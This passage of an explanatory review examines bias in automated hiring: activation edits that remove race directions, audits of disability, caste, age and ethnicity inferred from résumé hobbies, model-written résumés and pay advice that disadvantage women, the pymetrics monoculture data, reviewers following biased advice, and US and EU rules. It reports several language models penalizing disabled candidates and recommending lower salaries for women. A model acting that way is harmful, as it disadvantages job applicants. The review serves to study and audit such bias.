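The college on a résumé signals more than race. Two colleges that seem comparable may differ in prestige in a particular field, and Morehouse is a men's college, so its name also signals gender. Karvonen and Marks argue that race is still the main cause of the college gap, because an edit that removed the model's response to racially distinctive names also shrank the gap.

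### Moving activations to the midpoint

The edit changes the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it converts a text into. A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces one list for every token (a word or part of a word). Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in which these numbers can be shifted. For example, shifting them one way along a direction makes the model treat the text as more male, and shifting them the other way, as more female.

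Karvonen and Marks found the directions for race and gender using Tamkin and colleagues' invented decision scenarios, not résumés. They ran a four-step procedure separately for each trait and layer.

1. Run the model on texts about each of two groups, such as Black and White people, and average its activations for each group. Call the averages **r**₊ and **r**₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole list to length 1. This gives the direction **u**.
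3. Measure how far each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b* = ½(**r**₊·**u** + **r**₋·**u**). The dot stands for the usual product of two lists, in which matching numbers are multiplied and the results added up.
4. When the model reads a résumé, replace every activation **v** with **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**. This moves it to the midpoint along **u** and leaves everything at right angles to **u** unchanged.

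Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, with averages of (4, 1) for White names and (2, 1) for Black names, and both numbers vary equally. The difference is (2, 0), so **u** is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 3. If Emily's résumé produces (3.8, 5) and Lakisha's (2.1, 5), the edit turns both into (3, 5), and the model's output no longer differs between them. The edit leaves the second number, which might reflect work experience, unchanged. In a real model the separation is less clean, because a single direction may not capture everything the model associates with race.

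A simpler edit sets the position along **u** to zero instead of the midpoint. It worked for Mistral and Gemma-2 but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

The table shows the average race gap before and after the midpoint edit. Positive numbers again mean a gap in favor of Black candidates. The General Motors prompt included the top-10% rule. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

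| Model | Names, Meta text | Names, General Motors text | Colleges, Meta text | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 | −3.7 |

Every average gap by race or gender ended below 2.5 points. This is a strong result because the directions worked on real résumés even though they came from short invented scenarios about many kinds of decisions.

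The averages somewhat understate the gaps, though, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favored women by 5.4 points under one anti-bias instruction and men by 3.2 under another, which helped bring its average gender gap down to 0.7. An employer would use only one prompt, so the average may not reflect the gap in its own screening. Some of the variation is probably noise because the samples are so small, but the results don't show that the gap would be below 2.5 points for any particular prompt.

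The edit also changed the share of candidates each model advanced. With the Meta text, Gemma-3 12B had advanced 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates, and after the edit it advanced 67% of both. Mistral went from 34% and 46% to 33% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting the bias, but only moving both groups to the midpoint would have put Gemma at about 53% and Mistral at about 40%. The edit evidently affected something besides the difference between the groups.

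It is unknown whether the edit made the models worse at judging candidates. All the résumés came from the IT category, so there were no clearly unsuitable applicants to reject, and an exam on academic subjects is a poor substitute for testing whether the models can reject them. The 14-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's yes rate might mean that it stopped rejecting good candidates, or that it became worse at telling good candidates from bad ones.

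The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers. An employer who runs an open model has that access, but one who sends résumés to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini does not, and would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

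## Disability, caste, parenthood and identity inferred without a name

Any employer can delete names from résumés before sending them to a model, while few can edit the model's activations. But a résumé without a name may still mention an award for disabled students, an age or parental leave. Deleting names may not hide race or gender either, because languages, hobbies and even verb choice can suggest them.

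### Disability

In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko and colleagues (2024) made six longer versions of a team member's academic CV, each adding a few honors related to disability, such as a scholarship and a leadership award. Five versions pointed to a particular condition (autism, depression, deafness, blindness or cerebral palsy) and the sixth to disability in general. The team asked GPT-4 ten times per version to rank the longer CV against the original for a student research job.

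The longer CV contained everything in the original plus the extra honors, so it should have ranked first nearly every time. GPT-4 ranked it first in about a quarter of the 60 rankings. If the honors had made no difference, the rankings would have split about evenly, which suggests that the honors hurt the candidate. One of GPT-4's explanations listed less emphasis on leadership as a weakness of the CV with the autism leadership award.

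The researchers then gave GPT-4 standing instructions to avoid prejudice against disabled people and to follow the principles of disability justice, a movement led by disabled activists. With these instructions, GPT-4 ranked the longer CV first 37 times out of 60, still not far above an even split although it was the stronger of the two CVs. The benefit was uneven, with the autism version coming first in three rankings out of ten and the depression version in two, no better than before. All these rankings used one person's CV. No version added the same number of honors unrelated to disability, so part of the penalty could be for extra lines of any kind.

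*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias in LLM-Driven Candidate Selection* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested a plainer signal, the voluntary disability question on many American application forms. Among candidates with the same gender, race and qualifications, the models consistently favored those who said they had no disability. Candidates who declined to answer were also chosen less often than those who answered no. An employer can avoid this particular problem by leaving the form out of the prompt.

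In the broadest study, which covered 27 models and 177 occupations, Wang and colleagues found that disabled candidates were at a disadvantage against otherwise comparable ones. They also found that post-training amplified the role of disability, as it did for race and gender. So whatever in that training pushes models toward women and Black candidates does not seem to extend to disabled ones. Audits of race disagree about who gains, but all three of these disability studies found a disadvantage for disabled candidates.

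### Caste, age and the flags of 2023

Studies of caste have produced conflicting evidence. Roy and colleagues found no significant association between Indian surnames and either scores or shortlisting. Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *"They Are Uncultured"*, instead had eight models write conversations about recruitment and looked for covertly hostile views of the candidate. Seven of the models produced many such views, and the views were more extreme in conversations about caste than in those about race.

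These results are compatible. Asking a model to invent office talk about caste can lead it to draw on stereotypes, while a model scoring a résumé has to infer caste from the surname, and many Indian surnames are poor guides to caste. The models are also about two years apart. The surname test is more relevant to employers, though it doesn't measure how a model would treat an applicant whose résumé states a caste, for example through a scholarship reserved for certain groups.

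Age is harder to isolate than a name because it comes with a work history. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) changed only the stated age on Mexican CVs. The effect differed by occupation and was not linear, so a single figure for "age bias" would describe it badly. With this method, a 55-year-old with the work history of a 30-year-old also seems to have 25 years missing, and a model could mark the CV down for the gap rather than for the age. If an auditor instead lengthens the history to fit the age, a preference for experience can look like age bias, as it did at first in *Minimal But Conditional*.

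Age can also interact with gender. A study in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan found that language models amplify inaccurate stereotypes about older women common in online images and videos, as Stanford (2025) reports. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it evaluated résumés, it rated older men more highly. An audit that varies age and gender separately, then reports one average for each, could miss this interaction.

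Much less is known about the traits that produced the largest gaps in 2023. None of the later audits described here reports how a model released in 2025 or 2026 treats pregnancy, parental leave or party politics on a résumé, and none covers sexual orientation. The 2023 figures are a poor guide to current models, since the party gap shrank sharply even between two early versions of Claude. Rozado found that listing pronouns (he/him or she/her) next to a candidate's name slightly raised the odds of selection by newer models. Religion appears in the later tests mainly as part of an ethnic signal, as in a study from Singapore that removed names.

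### Languages and hobbies in Singapore

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one nameless résumé for each. They asked for small weaknesses, such as a missing secondary skill, so that scores could rise as well as fall. Then they added a section of personal details covering languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five sets of details for each combination of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian) and two genders. With the original, that makes 41 versions per job and 4,100 résumés.

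The résumés used deliberately stereotyped details. A résumé might list building custom PCs to suggest a man or baking pastries to suggest a woman. Volunteering at a mosque suggested a Malay candidate, and distributing food at a temple suggested an Indian one.

The team first asked 18 models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines two rates for each group. Precision (*P*) is the share of the model's guesses of that group that are right, and recall (*R*) is the share of the group's members that it finds:

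F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An average F1 of 1 across the groups means that every guess is right. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. To find out which details mattered, the team removed them one kind at a time. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Details on the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |
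| Languages | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Models could identify ethnicity from languages alone, while their inferences about gender improved gradually with the other details. But the test always removed languages last, so the drop to 0.130 occurred on résumés with no personal details left, where naming the same group every time would score 0.10. The test therefore can't show whether a model would identify a Malay candidate from the mosque and the musical ensemble alone.

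Two tasks tested whether the details changed the outcome. In one, a model compared each version with the original résumé, in both orders, and could declare a tie. In the other, it scored every version from 1 to 100, and the team calculated the share of jobs in which each group had a résumé with the top score. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the top scores. Chinese men usually did best. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scores.

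Tan and colleagues also report a much larger departure from their ideal, in which all 41 versions of a résumé tie for the top score. On average, a group had a top-scoring résumé in only 30% of jobs. This is a poor measure of bias, because if every change of hobby moved the score by a point at random, most versions would miss the top score without any group being at a disadvantage. The gap of 6 or 7 points between groups is more relevant, though it is slightly inflated because it compares each model's two most extreme groups.

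The 18 models ranked the groups in fairly similar orders, so chance is unlikely to explain the ranking. But the agreement may reflect the particular details in the résumés, because every model read the same five sets per group. A robotics club is reasonable evidence of technical interest, and a model might prefer it to baking without favoring men over women. In the scoring task, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. Most name audits of recent models have found the opposite, so this result fits a preference for the hobbies better than a preference for men.

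The ethnic gaps are harder to explain away. The order of the groups stayed similar whether men or women dominated the occupation. When the team changed only the languages on the résumé, all four models chose the Chinese version most often. None of the jobs required a particular language, but about three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model could still rate Mandarin as useful to an employer there.

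### The same test with languages held fixed

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether the languages listed on a résumé carry most of the identity signal. If they did, employers could solve much of the problem by deleting the list, which is as easy as deleting a name. The study gave every résumé the same line, "English (Professional proficiency)", and varied only the prose about community work, activities and interests.

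The researchers wrote 20 strong résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. One version was neutral. Each of the other 30 signalled one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese) at one of three levels of clarity, from explicit to subtle, with two passages for each combination. Nine open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters read all 620 résumés without a job description and, for each one, either named a background or answered that they couldn't tell.

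The models identified the intended background 75.7% of the time. They were always right with explicit clues, but with the subtlest clues the rate ranged from 8.6% for one model to 69.0% for another. So deleting languages does not make a résumé anonymous, although with faint clues the risk of identification depends a lot on the model. An audit that uses only obvious clues, as the Singapore study largely did, can't detect those differences between models.

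Chen and Xiao then looked for an effect on screening and detected none. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, another case of saturation. The design made this likely, because every résumé met all the mandatory criteria and at least 80% of the desirable ones.

The scores are more informative. Comparing minority candidates with Anglo ones limited any effect shared by the minority groups to less than 0.13 points out of 100. A group with a gap of that size would lose about six places per thousand at a cutoff of 80, if losses are proportional to those An, Huang and colleagues estimated. Individual groups could still face larger effects, because a penalty for Vietnamese candidates and an advantage for Indian ones could offset each other.

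The two studies varied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that languages alone could change who won, while Chen and Xiao held languages constant. The Singapore study also included commercial models and résumés with deliberate weaknesses. Models may infer ethnicity from prose but respond mainly to languages.

Chen and Xiao's third experiment reproduces the problem with forced choices. Each résumé with a personal section competed against the same résumé without one. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared them at least 94% of the time. When it forbade ties, the models mostly chose whichever candidate was presented first. A comparison with Anglo candidates under the no-ties prompt produced an adverse impact ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when ties were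 allowed.

The models also preferred résumés that included the section. Under forced choice, the neutral section won 64.8% of the time, and the five ethnic versions won between 58.8% and 63.4%. Chen and Xiao attribute this to a preference for complete résumés, which explains why every version won more than half the time, but not why the neutral version's win rate was 1.4 to 6 percentage points higher than the others. A slight penalty for any ethnic marker would fit this gap better than a penalty for minorities, since one of the five versions was Anglo.

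### Résumés that a model wrote

Applicants increasingly have a language model write the résumé too, and the model can add clues about gender that the applicant never chose. A team at Bocconi University tested both the writing and the screening in *Automating Inequality?*, published in *PNAS* on November 16, 2026. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the registered plan for the study, sets out three conditions in which the prompt describes the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without mentioning gender.

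*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study in which six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 American occupations, or 60 per model and occupation. The résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a separate program on the remaining words. In 81% of cases, it correctly guessed whether the model had been writing for a woman or a man.

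When the models then scored the candidates, women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. The average gap across all occupations was close to zero, as Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) also reports.

In a simulated first round of selection, women's chances in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. If scores follow a bell curve, this gap implies a shift of at least 0.12 standard deviations, wherever the cutoff lies. A shift of 0.12 is about the size of GPT-3.5's preference for White names in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Although the average gender gap across occupations is zero, women who apply to be electricians and men who apply to be nurses are still at a disadvantage.

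In SMC España's collection of reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this canceling explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the disagreement. But the models tested by Rozado and by An, Huang and colleagues favored women even in most jobs that few women hold, so the mix of occupations can't account for those results. It may have mattered that both audits used identical résumés for men and women instead of having a model write them separately.

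For pay, by contrast, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average when the prompt stated gender, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference reached about $186 in the occupations with the widest real pay gaps. When a name signaled gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT-5.4 tended to recommend more. A woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request could therefore get a figure that is too low before any employer is involved.

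Instructions did not fix the bias in the scores. Asking for gender neutrality barely changed them, and asking the models to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. Giving the models detailed facts about education and experience made the men's and women's résumés more alike, presumably because the models had less to invent, but the scoring remained biased.

### Deleting names as a remedy

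Public-sector employers in Australia have tried removing names, gender and nationality from applications, assuming that reviewers then can't tell who is applying. Deleting the name does stop it from affecting a language model, as in Rozado's study, where the CVs contained no other clue to gender. But real CVs usually contain other clues, and in Karvonen and Marks's test, a college affiliation was enough to preserve much of the racial gap.

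Whether deleting names helps also depends on the direction of the bias. Many recent models slightly favor women and Black candidates when they see names, so deleting the names would lower those groups' chances a little. In a 2017 trial in the Australian public service, Hiscox and colleagues found that human reviewers were also slightly more likely to shortlist women and minority candidates when they could see who the candidates were. An employer may still prefer anonymous résumés because they treat applicants alike, but it shouldn't expect a more diverse shortlist.

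For other signals, deletion can remove evidence of merit along with the identity. Deleting an autism leadership award prevents a penalty for autism, but it also removes the award. An employer could change the line to "leadership award" to keep the merit without the diagnosis, though someone or something has to read the résumé first. Chen and Xiao point out that a simple filter can't find clues in prose because they don't sit in a labeled field, and removing the whole section also removes useful information. Deleting the section from every résumé avoids singling out particular applicants, since everyone loses the same kind of information, although those with the most relevant volunteering lose more.

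In the Bocconi team's study, the screening model scored the same résumé differently when the stated gender changed. Removing the gender label would stop that, but the model also responded to differences in wording, which no deletion would fix. A model that scores "led" above "supported" will give many women's AI-written résumés lower scores even if it never infers that the applicant is a woman.

An audit that varies names can't detect a gap between groups once names have been removed from the résumés. An employer who wants to know whether removing them worked has to vary the remaining details, such as languages, college or prose style, and test each kind of job separately.

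## Screening tools in use and the people who follow their advice

Most of the evidence from real hiring concerns tools other than chatbots. The largest study covers algorithms that scored people on computer games, and the best-known lawsuit is about software that matches applicants' skills to job postings. Both are still useful to compare with the audits, because the audits involve no real applicants and no employer acts on the results.

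### Four million applications, one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

The algorithms scored applicants on 12 or 16 short online games, not on their résumés. The games were meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, planning and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and on average 58.2% did. Because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend"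 as a rejection, although they could not see what employers did with the advice.

With all applications pooled, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3), above the 0.8 warning threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers also pooled the data and found nothing to prompt scrutiny.

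But US guidelines apply the ratio to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested every position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing hundreds of positions.

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
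|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 0.8% | not reported |
| White | 877 | 0.5% | not reported |

If the algorithms had recommended everyone in those positions at the top group's rate, another 11,513 Black and 29,320 Asian applications would have advanced. Dividing these numbers by each group's applications to those positions gives average gaps of 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. Most name audits find gaps of a few points, but these positions were selected because their gaps were large. The pooled gap between White and Black applicants was 5.8 points.

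Comparing each group with the group that did best tends to exaggerate gaps, because luck partly decides which group does best. But luck is unlikely to explain most of the result, because Hispanic applicants, who were nearly as numerous as Black applicants, were compared the same way and rarely showed adverse impact.

The team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, misstates two points. It reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to a position with adverse impact on their group, but 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. It also claims that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study can't show because it has no record of whom the same employers would have chosen without the tools.

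### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens for nine warehouse positions and one finance position.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine warehouse positions | 540 of 900 (60%) | 522 of 900 (58%) | 0.97 |
| One finance position | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| All ten pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 562 of 1,000 (56%) | 0.94 |

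The finance position's ratio is well below the warning threshold, but the position accounts for only a tenth of the applications, so it barely affects the pooled ratio. This can happen even if the warehouse positions don't favor Black applicants.

Pooling can even reverse a gap when the groups apply for different jobs. Suppose a vendor recommends 80% of White applicants and 60% of Black applicants for a warehouse position, and 40% and 28% for a finance position. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is below 0.8 for both jobs. Now suppose 300 of the 400 Black applicants apply for the warehouse position and 300 of the 400 White applicants apply for the finance position. The vendor recommends 208 Black applicants (52%) and 200 White applicants (50%), so Black applicants appear to have a slight advantage in the pooled figures.

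When Bommasani and colleagues grouped positions into broad occupations such as management or sales, the ratios rose above 0.8 in every occupation except architecture and engineering. But grouping similar jobs this way doesn't solve the problem.

### Real outcomes and the effect of identity

The pymetrics algorithms never received applicants' names, so a name audit would find no gap, yet they recommended some groups much less often than others. By contrast, if a language model recommends 50% of résumés under White names and 48% of the same résumés under Black names, the ratio of the two rates is 0.96. The model would pass the four-fifths rule in a pool of equally qualified applicants, even though it treats people differently because of their names.

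A résumé audit isolates the effect of identity, while Bommasani and colleagues measured what happened to real people, who differed in how they played the games and perhaps in how well they would have done the job. The researchers had no independent measure of these people's ability and could not check whether the scores predicted performance. A ratio below 0.8 can start an investigation under US law, but it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law.

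The reason for the gaps is also unknown. An algorithm that selects people who play like current staff may pass over a group that plays differently on average, whether or not the difference matters for the job. Some comparisons by race may also be between people in different countries, since London was the most common city in the data. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the rest may have had different outcomes.

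pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each algorithm it built, and outside researchers had confirmed that seven of its algorithms were trained under such a constraint. That did not guarantee equal outcomes once real applicants arrived. An employer who audits a language model before buying it would likewise need to keep checking selection rates for each position afterward.

### Rejected everywhere

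Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same people kept being rejected, since pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. If position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants and the decisions are independent, the chance of rejection from all *k* positions is

(1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ)

If rejections were independent, the average rejection rate of 41.8% would leave about 3% of people who applied to four positions without a recommendation. In the data, 10% got none. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none, compared with 0.02% under the same rough calculation. The study's own baseline, which used the actual rejection rate for each position, also predicted too few people with no recommendation at every number of applications.

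The team contrasts this with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which the pattern of rejections matched what employers deciding independently would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline's invented applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in appeal, and employers would probably turn down some of the same people even if they used separate methods.

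In a simulation, the team had 495 of the algorithms score 939 applicants, and 52 algorithms recommended even the least successful applicant. People could therefore avoid being rejected everywhere by applying widely, but they needed about 25 applications to bring that risk below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the algorithms' decisions were independent. The experiment didn't involve language models, but a chatbot that marks down an applicant's college or hobby for one employer may well do the same for another.

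### Do reviewers correct a biased tool?

A biased recommendation does less harm if the person who reads it can correct it. In the University of Washington's account of an experiment on whether people do so, lead author Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which four out of five organizations using screening tools said a person reviews every application before it is rejected.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The decisions covered 16 jobs, half with average pay of $110,000 to $135,000 and half with $30,000 to $35,000. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other participants had rated all four work histories as similar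 in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that included that person. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants made their first decision without advice. They then made three more with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. One set was neutral. Another had a moderate bias, which either followed the preference of the embedding models in Wilson and Caliskan's ranking audit or reversed it. The most severe set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

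The table shows how often the recommendations favored White candidates and how often people then chose two White candidates instead of one.

| Recommendations | Well-paid jobs: tool | Well-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: tool | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate, toward White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
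| Moderate, toward other candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe, toward White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe, toward other candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

With moderate bias, people's choices were within about 6 percentage points of the recommendations, and none of the differences was significant. With severe bias, their choices fell 9 to 15 points short of following the tool completely.

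The design partly explains why participants followed the tool's advice so closely. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the advice didn't mean picking a worse one. Participants also had to make a choice, which lets a small influence decide the result, as it does when a model is forced to choose. The tool never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would follow it toward a worse choice. The participants weren't professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. In real screening, people may resist bad advice more often, but they also face many choices between nearly equal candidates, where they have little reason to resist the advice.

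### What made people follow less

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening instead of afterward. The test measures how quickly a person links racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs about 13% more often. The University of Washington described this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the result because no individual comparison was statistically significant and the pattern was in which groups people chose for which jobs. The test did not measurably change how closely they followed the recommendations.

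Skepticism about the tool limited its influence only in some cases. Among people who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias in the stereotyped direction (White men for well-paid jobs, other men for low-paid ones) changed decisions by only 4% on average, while severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49%. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but the result could matter for recent language models, many of which slightly favor Black candidates. A reviewer watching for the familiar kind of discrimination might not notice the opposite preference.

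### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The audit covers only race and gender, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so it would not detect bias based on age or disability.

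The required audit compares selection rates among groups of past applicants and doesn't require anyone to submit the same résumé under different names. When there are too few past decisions to analyze, the city's rules allow other test data, which may include results from a résumé audit.

A vendor can supply data from several employers together, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example seems to pool all of it. On that reading, pymetrics could have published a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants without revealing that about 80 positions showed adverse impact.

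Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if the tool's output is the only factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters review every recommendation might conclude that the law doesn't apply, even if the recruiters follow the tool as closely as Wilson's participants did.

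Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found published audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The agency has promised to enforce the law more actively.

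### The case against Workday

More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's hiring software. Derek Mobley has sued the company, but the court has not yet ruled on whether its tools discriminate. In May 2025, the federal court in San Francisco let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. More than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent applicants nationwide on race, sex and disability claims.

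On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject those wider classes and break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A hearing is set for March 9, 2027. Workday argues that employers made the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

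One of those features, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's materials with a job posting and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "fair" or "low", according to the court's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* Researchers with access to the feature could audit it with résumés that differ only in signs of age. The results could help the plaintiffs, whose expert had no age data and, by Workday's account, declined to give an opinion on causation.

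The case doesn't require such an audit, however. The plaintiffs rely on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a group, regardless of intent. A court could consider a résumé audit as expert evidence, but the audit would not replace evidence about what happened to real applicants. The pymetrics data show that pooled figures can hide adverse impact if it varies by position, but such variation also gives Workday an argument against trying thousands of jobs together. The court rejected a similar argument at the preliminary stage in 2025, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025).

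### European rules on recruitment

The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk by default. Under the original timetable, given by Bommasani and colleagues, suppliers and users of these systems must comply from August 2, 2026. That date may no longer hold, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this category to December 2027 at the latest.

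The Act requires suppliers to manage risk but doesn't prescribe a particular test of hiring bias. A supplier could use a résumé audit as part of that risk management, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that their position-level method could serve the same purpose.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the Brookings article *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson's team argues that such rules aren't enough because reviewers can't reliably detect a tool's bias and correct for it. Testing that claim would require auditing the reviewers' decisions as well as the model's answers.
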